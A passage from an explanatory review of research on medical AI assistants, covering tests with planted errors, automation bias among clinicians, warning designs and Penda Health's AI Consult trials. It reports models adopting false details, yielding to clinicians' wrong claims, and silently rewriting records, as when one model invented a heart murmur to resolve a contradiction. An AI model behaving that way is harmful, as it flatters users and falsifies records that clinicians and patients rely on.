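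The researchers then added a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate, which cut the errors "nearly in half", according to the Mount Sinai hospital group's account of the study, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Even if the warning had halved the errors, a model would still have been wrong in at least a quarter of cases.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that without a warning, GPT-5 adopted the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. The prompt had a much larger effect than the general warnings about uncertainty had on models' stated confidence, perhaps because it concerned the input, which contained the error.

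But every case in these experiments contained a false detail, so a model that flagged every detail as false would have scored perfectly. A fair test of the prompt would add cases with details that are unusual but real, and count how often the model wrongly flags them.

It is debatable how much we can learn about ordinary mistakes from tests with invented terms. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the 2025 experiment as unlike real-world conditions because the misinformation was intentional. A vet is more likely to type the wrong drug than a nonexistent test. But with invented terms, the right response is never in dispute, because nobody can correctly interpret a serum neurostatin level.

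Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a more realistic test from February 2026. Researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries and tested nine models on them. In one summary, the false recommendation was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus, and several models accepted it as ordinary advice.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 45 orthodontic questions that each contained an invented element. The tests ran in late May and early June 2026, without a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed uncertainty in 42% of its answers. The other models, including GPT-4o, did so less often, with Llama 3.3 at 9%. Software measured uncertainty by counting hedging phrases, so the 42% may include answers that hedged but missed the invented element.

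### When the clinician supplies the false detail

A model is more likely to accept a false premise from the clinician than one in an old note, because it is answering that person. In the ROUNDS experiment, every model became less accurate after reading a wrong diagnosis attributed to experienced clinicians. To measure this effect, researchers have to distinguish errors caused by agreeing with the user from errors caused by a lack of knowledge. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a second model to judge whether a wrong answer matches the user's false claim. The judge ignores politeness, so an answer that begins "You're right to consider that" and then gives the correct diagnosis does not count as giving in.

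A model's response to invented sources seems to depend on when it sees them. In an experiment described in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), invented sources supplied with the question made models more likely to agree, but those supplied after the model had answered made agreement less likely. The paper also cites work from 2023 in which the question "Are you sure?" made models abandon correct answers. A clinician therefore can't test a diagnosis by challenging it, because the model may change its answer without any new evidence.

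More capable models may not solve the problem. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study in which larger models resisted false beliefs better, but reasoning models sometimes justified those beliefs. A clinician could find such an answer more convincing than plain agreement.

Prompts help somewhat when the false premise comes as an unsafe instruction. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports a 2026 test of 20 open-weight models on 601 cases. Reminders to verify or escalate such requests lowered the rate of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The researchers also repeated cases in groups of ten runs. The model gave the same type of response every time in only 80.4% of these groups, so a tool might object to an unsafe request once and comply when it is repeated.

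### Reporting a conflict without hiding the choice

A model that resolves a contradiction without flagging it can make the record worse. One MEDEC note describes a young man who collapsed while playing baseball. The note gives a diagnosis of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that usually causes a murmur, but states that he had no murmur. The correct diagnosis was hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the conflict but, instead of correcting the diagnosis, replaced the sentence about the absent murmur with one that described a murmur. In another note, GPT-4 changed a pulse of 120 to 100.

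The prompt required a corrected sentence, so the models had to choose between the two statements. But anyone who read only Claude's version would believe that a doctor had heard a murmur. If the models had flagged the contradiction and shown both statements, the reader would have gone back to the patient or the original findings.

When a patient's account conflicts with the medical record, either could be wrong. In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, Pugh, Yang and Sutherland (2026) note that the patient's account is current but depends on memory, while the record is validated but often out of date. Their software stores the two separately, labels each discrepancy by type and severity, and lists the record entries involved. The researchers, who work for Verily Health, tested it on 26 patients over 675 coaching sessions, some of them synthetic.

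Severity labels could help with false alarms, since a tool could interrupt the clinician for a conflict about penicillin and leave a misspelt address for later. The right threshold depends on what clinicians do with the flags. None of the benchmarks or experiments described here measured whether clinicians act on them, and all used human cases.

When two entries in a record conflict, a model can indicate which is more likely to be correct. If a 2019 entry lists a penicillin allergy and a 2024 letter reports negative allergy tests, the model can flag that the letter probably supersedes the entry and cite both so the doctor can check. Presenting the conflict as an open question would prompt the doctor to order tests the patient has already had.

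## How do clinicians respond to wrong advice and to warnings about it?

Since 2025, several researchers have tested whether clinicians act on warnings or overrule mistakes, sometimes by giving them deliberately wrong advice. These tests have to involve clinicians because benchmark scores cannot show what clinicians do.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the most direct test. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models' capabilities, prompt writing and critical evaluation of output. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to open GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half,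 the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
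| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors affected physicians' performance only in those three, the average loss there was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was presumably larger among those who did.

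The trial doesn't show that the training failed, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost more.

It also doesn't show how much damage the errors did. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups received GPT-4o's advice, so there was no unaided group for comparison. Suppose physicians score 75% on a case alone, 90% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. The trial would measure a gap of 28 points, but the wrong advice would have lowered scores by only 13. The other 15 points would come from the correct advice that the group given wrong advice didn't receive. Even a doctor who spotted the error and ignored the advice could do worse than a colleague who received correct advice.

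Wrong advice probably causes some of the loss in accuracy. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in reply to the *NEJM AI* trial that its result is the ordinary effect of wrong information and is not specific to machines. A doctor who reads "migraine" in a referral letter may also stop thinking about meningitis, and that would not be automation bias. Rodman is not hostile to this kind of research; he co-authored the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues.

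The trial cannot show whether the objection is right because no group received the same errors from a human source. A better experiment would give two groups of doctors identical recommendations, telling one group that they came from GPT-4o and the other that they came from an experienced colleague. A third group would get no advice. If wrong advice lowered scores equally under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If it lowered scores more under the GPT-4o label, doctors would be giving the advice extra weight because it came from a model. Fang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on models instead of doctors.

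Changing only the label would not test the effect of the text's style. A colleague's hurried note looks less authoritative than a tidy page listing findings for and against each diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

The best remedy for wrong advice depends on why doctors follow it. If they trust machines too much, telling them how often the model is wrong might help. If any plausible error misleads them, whether it comes from a machine or a person, that warning will help less, and it may work better to have them think the case through before they read anyone's opinion.

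Rodman and Zwaan also propose a different standard for such trials. In *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* (*BMJ Quality & Safety*, 2026), they argue that researchers should ask whether a clinician and a model together do better than human reasoning alone. A trial can't meet that standard without a group of clinicians working unaided, even if its planted errors are carefully designed.

### Does experience protect?

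*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
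|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right. It helped considerably when they were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. This study also had no participants who received the same suggestions from a human.

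Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report an even sharper contrast. Their software uses BioBERT, an older kind of language model that labels sentences instead of writing text, to mark signs of autism in a child's record and suggest a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees 0%, but the published percentages imply only ten such decisions, six by trained clinicians and four by trainees. The trained clinicians also did slightly better with wrong suggestions than with right ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. Participants' confidence was high whether or not the software was right, so a supervisor could not have used a trainee's confidence to decide which cases to check.

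### A traffic light beside the advice

The Pakistani team then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June. The team randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two cues. The study again used six vignettes, three with planted errors, and the physicians decided whether to consult the advice. Physicians who had the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

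One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, displayed above every recommendation. The other was a confidence rating for the particular case, with a coloured light. ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces the trial's registration under the same title and describes how the light worked. Three models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above that figure but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 85%, some invented ratings would give:

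| Ratings by the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 55%, 65% | 70% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 70% | 90% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the middle row, one model's rating indicates substantial doubt, but this doesn't show in the average. A developer who wanted to catch more errors could base the light on the lowest rating, though this would also cause more false alarms.

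Every physician in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so physicians could not have used it to tell which three recommendations were wrong. The light is therefore more likely to have helped. But the figure might have made physicians more careful with every case, or helped them interpret the colours. Separating the effects would take four groups: one with no cue, one with the figure alone, one with the light alone and one with both.

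The light was based on ratings from three models, which the registration names as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. Two of these come from companies other than ChatGPT's maker, so the light did not depend only on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answers. The result is therefore weak evidence for an assistant that shows its own confidence beside its diagnosis, especially as such self-ratings often don't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

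Planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in practice, because a model that can solve the case has a good chance of noticing advice that the researchers deliberately made wrong. Similar models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes naturally, and the light could then be orange or even green.

The effect of the cues also depends on how often the advice is wrong. The 7.6 points average over three flawed and three sound recommendations. Suppose a warning adds 20 points in flawed cases, because physicians stop following bad advice, but costs 5 in sound ones, because they also doubt good advice:

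- Half the advice is flawed: (0.5 × 20) − (0.5 × 5) = a gain of 7.5 points
- One recommendation in ten is flawed: (0.1 × 20) − (0.9 × 5) = a loss of 2.5 points

With these invented numbers, the warning helps only if more than one recommendation in five is wrong. Separate results for the flawed and sound cases would show whether the cues led clinicians to rely on the advice appropriately or just to rely on it less.

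The 7.6-point gain with the cues does not show that they recovered about half of the 14 points lost to planted errors, because the two trials used different scoring rules. In the registration of the 2025 trial, the best top diagnosis earned two points. In the traffic-light trial it earned 18, according to the copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026), while each plausible diagnosis or correct finding earned one. The 7.6-point gain therefore depends far more on the top diagnosis than the 14-point loss does.

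Other evidence suggests that a warning about uncertainty can work better than an explanation. Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which explicit uncertainty cues beside an AI prediction brought clinicians' trust closer to the software's reliability, and another in which explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate. Explanations can still help, as the step-by-step text did for radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, although the advice in that format was also right more often.

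### Who should answer first?

A developer can also have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so that she cannot fixate on the model's first idea. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this design with one in which the model answered first, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked on the six vignettes from the trial by Goh and colleagues and were scored the same way.

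Both groups used a version of GPT-4 with a long system prompt. In the model-first group, physicians pasted in the vignette and read five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. In the commit-first group, physicians answered with their usual resources, pasted in the vignette with their answers, read the model's analysis, and then revised or kept their answers. The system also produced a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. Model-first physicians could open this table after reading the analysis, and commit-first physicians were supposed to see it immediately.

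| Condition | Average score | Gain over usual resources, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then model | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model first, then physician | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| Model alone | 87% | – |

The order did not significantly affect the overall score. The model-first group did score 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to a clinical decision.

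This result is only weak evidence against making doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's advice, because committing first should help mainly when the advice is wrong. In this experiment the advice was good and nobody had planted errors, so whichever order made physicians follow it more closely would tend to produce better results. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with planted errors to find out whether committing first protects against wrong advice.

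Physicians in the commit-first group answered before seeing the model's advice, so the researchers could count how often their answers got worse afterwards. The score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four. The same count is impossible for the model-first group, because those physicians gave no answers before reading the advice. Nearly all physicians in both groups said the model's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses.

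Part of the improvement may have come from looking at the case twice, since anyone might do a little better on a second reading, even without a model. The commit-first physicians' initial answers served as the baseline for both groups.

The order also affected the model. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the model's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of commit-first cases, compared with 3% of model-first cases. The system prompt had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. A doctor may therefore mistake a repetition of her own diagnoses for an independent second opinion. Software could prevent this by sending the model only the vignette, storing its analysis, and displaying it after the doctor commits.

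Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the design, because physicians with ordinary ChatGPT had barely improved in the earlier trial and the model alone scored about the same in both. But only 8% of participants in the newer trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. A facilitator also demonstrated the system to participants and reminded them that it could be wrong. Nobody in the newer trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so these differences could explain some of the gains. The system also departed from its prompt at times, omitting the comparison table in 10% of commit-first cases.

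Two other studies in which people answered before seeing a model's output found that they can change their answers for the worse or fail to benefit after seeing it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses for one case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the chatbot as less influential than both of these groups did. The students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their ranking, but not whether the change was an improvement.

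In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not help. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so some of them presumably noticed a problem. The analysis combines answers that stayed the same with those that got worse, even though an unchanged answer may mean that the physician sensibly ignored bad advice. The odds ratio for this combined outcome was 46, with an interval from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is practically unknown.

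### Advice during the consultation

In all of these experiments, clinicians read a finished case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians had to collect the findings themselves. In April and May 2025, 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o from 40 difficult cases. The simulated patients answered the physicians' questions but were instructed not to volunteer a diagnosis.

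In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, a commercial assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. It ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and retrieved passages from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. Physicians then submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right more often in assisted consultations, by 9.2 points, but this difference could be due to chance (−1.0 to 20.1). Assisted consultations took about 11% longer.

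The study's design favored the assistant because the physicians could not consult any other source in either condition. In practice, a doctor without the assistant could look something up. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The study's most useful feature is its measure of over-reliance. The software also generated diagnoses in the unassisted consultations but did not display them, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its diagnoses.

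| When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong | Physician's first diagnosis matched it |
|---|---|
| Physician saw the suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Physician did not see it | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant was wrong, 57% of physicians who saw its suggestion made the same mistake, but so did 40% of unassisted physicians, from whom the suggestion was hidden, perhaps because the case naturally pointed to that diagnosis. The adjusted difference of 17 points is therefore a better estimate of over-reliance than the 57%, though it is imprecise (−2.7 to 36.8). The data are compatible both with no over-reliance and with the assistant misleading physicians in more than a third of the consultations where it was wrong.

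Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases, where it helped most, and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Much of this pattern could come from how the researchers defined difficulty, though it also fits the worry that advice distracts doctors who would have managed without it. They based difficulty on how unassisted physicians did in the same study, with an average of three unassisted consultations per case. If all three happened to succeed, the case counted as easy, and assisted physicians could only match that record or fall short of it. Likewise, they could only match or improve on the record in a case where all three happened to fail. The researchers describe the finding as hypothesis-generating. A fair test would take the difficulty ratings from other physicians.

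### What vignettes can and cannot show

Vignettes let researchers give doctors wrong advice on purpose, which would be unethical with real patients. Every doctor also sees the same mistake, so researchers can isolate its effect more cleanly than they could in an observational study of a working clinic.

Experiments with planted errors cannot show how often clinicians get wrong advice in practice. Researchers plant many errors because rare ones would require a much larger trial. In both Pakistani trials, the group that saw the errors got wrong advice in half of the cases, and in the mammogram study the advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. If a flawed recommendation lowers performance by 28 points, the average loss is 14 points when half of the recommendations are flawed but 1.4 points when one in twenty is. However, each flawed recommendation might do more damage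 when errors are rare, because a doctor who has seen 19 good answers in a row has less reason to check the next one. An experiment with six vignettes cannot reproduce months of that experience.

Other differences from practice could bias the results in either direction. The Pakistani physicians had over 12 minutes per vignette, more than many clinicians have for a whole consultation, so they could have checked more than usual. They also knew they were in a study, which probably made them more suspicious. But a vignette leaves out later events that can correct a first diagnosis, such as a patient getting worse overnight, a new rash or a contradictory laboratory result. In a clinic, some of the mistakes counted in the study would have been noticed before they did harm.

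Everett and colleagues add that the format may favour the model, because language models learn from large amounts of text that include structured cases.

The outcomes researchers measure may be too narrow. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. In the example of the thirsty dog, the assistant's best contribution was the question about prednisolone, which the vet could neither follow nor overrule as she would a diagnosis. The Spanish assistant also suggested questions, but the researchers scored the physicians on the diagnoses they submitted, not on whether they had asked anything they would otherwise have missed.

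## What happened when these tools were used with real patients?

Much of the evidence from real patients concerns AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work in the background at Penda Health in Kenya. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. These officers treat the full range of illnesses, often with no doctor to consult.

### How AI Consult works during a visit

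The clinical officer types her notes into Penda's record system as usual. Whenever she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends GPT-4o what she has entered about the visit so far. The response takes under three seconds on average and comes in one of three colours:

- Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no problem.
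- Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which she can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up, which she has to read and acknowledge before she can continue.

She can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. If she does change something, the model checks the visit again.

Korom and colleagues give the example of a two-year-old who had been vomiting. The clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but left out anaemia, which a blood test had shown. After a red alert flagged the anaemia, the clinician added it to the diagnosis. The child had no fever and a negative test for streptococcus, which both count against bacterial tonsillitis, but the alert did not flag this, and the tonsillitis diagnosis stayed in the record.

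Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows results for the main period, which began on 1 March.

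| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

These figures imply that, by the panel's standard, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49% with AI Consult, and the share with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%.

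The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so it is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

A more serious problem is that the panel saw only the notes. If a clinician asked about drug allergies but did not write down the answer, the visit looked the same as one in which she never asked. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study its users wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping. Record-keeping explains the fall in wrong prescriptions less convincingly, because deleting an unnecessary antibiotic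 changes what the patient takes.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors work at OpenAI. Keeping the panel from knowing which group it was rating protected the ratings from bias, but it did not protect the choice of analyses.

### Red alerts and alert fatigue

AI Consult risked causing alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many of them. It returned about 7.5 responses per visit, and at the start of the study the first check in at least one category was red in 45% of visits. At that rate, a clinician with 20 patients a day would see red pop-ups in about nine visits.

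Software faults can make the problem worse. In early testing, the software treated acknowledging a red alert as leaving a field, so it ran another check and sometimes showed another alert. Penda's engineers fixed this before the launch. Clinicians later complained that the advice kept changing and that they got red alerts for injections even when they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

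To measure how clinicians responded, Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. It could do this for both groups because AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access. The share was initially 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that the alerts had almost no effect at first. It later fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

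Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI Consult in the first month (interval −3 to 11) and 13% lower in the main period. Between the two periods, Penda started what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician was told her own rate of unresolved red alerts and how she ranked among her colleagues.

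Coaching may explain much of this change, but Penda also repaired the software during the first month. Engineers sped up slow responses and adjusted the prompts. Early on, the red pop-ups did not always appear. One infant with fever and low oxygen died in this period. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of coaching from that of the repairs.

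Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts is also risky, because a clinician can clear an alert by changing the notes without changing the care, and one who rightly rejects bad advice gets a worse rank. Treatment errors were least common in visits that ended green for treatment, but the panel still found them in 34% of those visits, compared with 54% of those that ended yellow and 68% of those that ended red. For the choice of tests, error rates were about 30% for all three colours.

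Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started red had fallen from 45% to 35% by the end of the study. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, but they may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Checking also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without.

### Did patients recover more often?

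Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 40% answered. Of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial to measure patients' recovery properly. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which now ran on a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed results for 9,347 of them. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

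The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for the same symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, missed diagnoses, and death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that patients did better or worse with the tool.

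The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI Consult group and 24 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic tended to do worse for unrelated reasons, the raw totals would make AI Consult look harmful. The adjusted figure is the better estimate. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but it doesn't mention that slightly more patients in the AI Consult group had a treatment failure.

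There were also too few serious events to establish that the tool is safe. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinical officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But when Agweyu and colleagues looked at particular decisions, they found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small. The antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients with a fever, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

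AI Consult reduced spending on antibiotics by an average of 15 US cents per patient. The model cost 4 cents per patient to run, not including software development, training or the clinicians' time.

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice completely in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23% (232 cases). The reviewers considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. On these figures, acting on only part of good advice was a more common problem than ignoring it. The reviewers may have been too harsh in some cases, because a clinician can have a good reason, such as a drug being out of stock, and not write it down.

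### Why a larger trial would be needed

About 94 failures were expected in each group, and chance alone could easily change that count by ten or more, so a tool that prevented ten failures could not be distinguished from one that prevented none.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients needed in each group:

patients per group = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

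Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the failure rates without and with the tool. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the expected benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

Agweyu and colleagues also allowed for similarities between patients of the same clinician, which made the trial 1.5 times as large, and for losing 10% of patients. With those allowances, the totals for both groups are roughly:

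| Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate with it | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 243,000 |

The researchers had planned for the first row, with a target of 9,000 visits. They write that failures were rarer than expected, but the 2.0% rate in the comparison group matched their assumption. They were optimistic in assuming that a warning system could halve treatment failures, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

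Researchers could instead choose a more common outcome, such as errors in the notes. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that a model's effect is harder to identify in outcomes such as deaths, which matter more to patients but have many other causes.

A 14-day outcome can also miss a benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told WEMU about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his raised heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might have recovered from his cold within two weeks and been counted as a treatment success. One case can't show how often this happens, but the possibility is why researchers also measure the quality of care. They then need to check whether care that looks better in the notes is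 better for the patient.

### Checking the advice against the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested language model feedback at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version. A physician who had seen neither plan then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards rated both plans without being told which was which. The ratings cover about 450 patients because a software error initially always put the unassisted plan before the revised one.

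Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians mostly disagreed, finding at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions did not significantly change that figure. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

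The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, to check whether the health workers had wanted to test the right people.

| Condition | Tests ordered by health worker alone | Tests ordered after the advice | Tests ordered by physician | Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54% | 50% | 24% | 2.6% |
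| Urinary infection | 8% | 12% | 4% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9% | 15% | 5% | 10.9% |

The advice reduced unnecessary malaria tests, but among the additional tests with a known result, only one of 27 for anaemia and one of 15 for urinary infection was positive. The share of patients with an undetected condition barely changed. Physicians and health workers both failed to order a test in about nine out of ten cases of anaemia, so agreement with the physician is an imperfect standard for good care.

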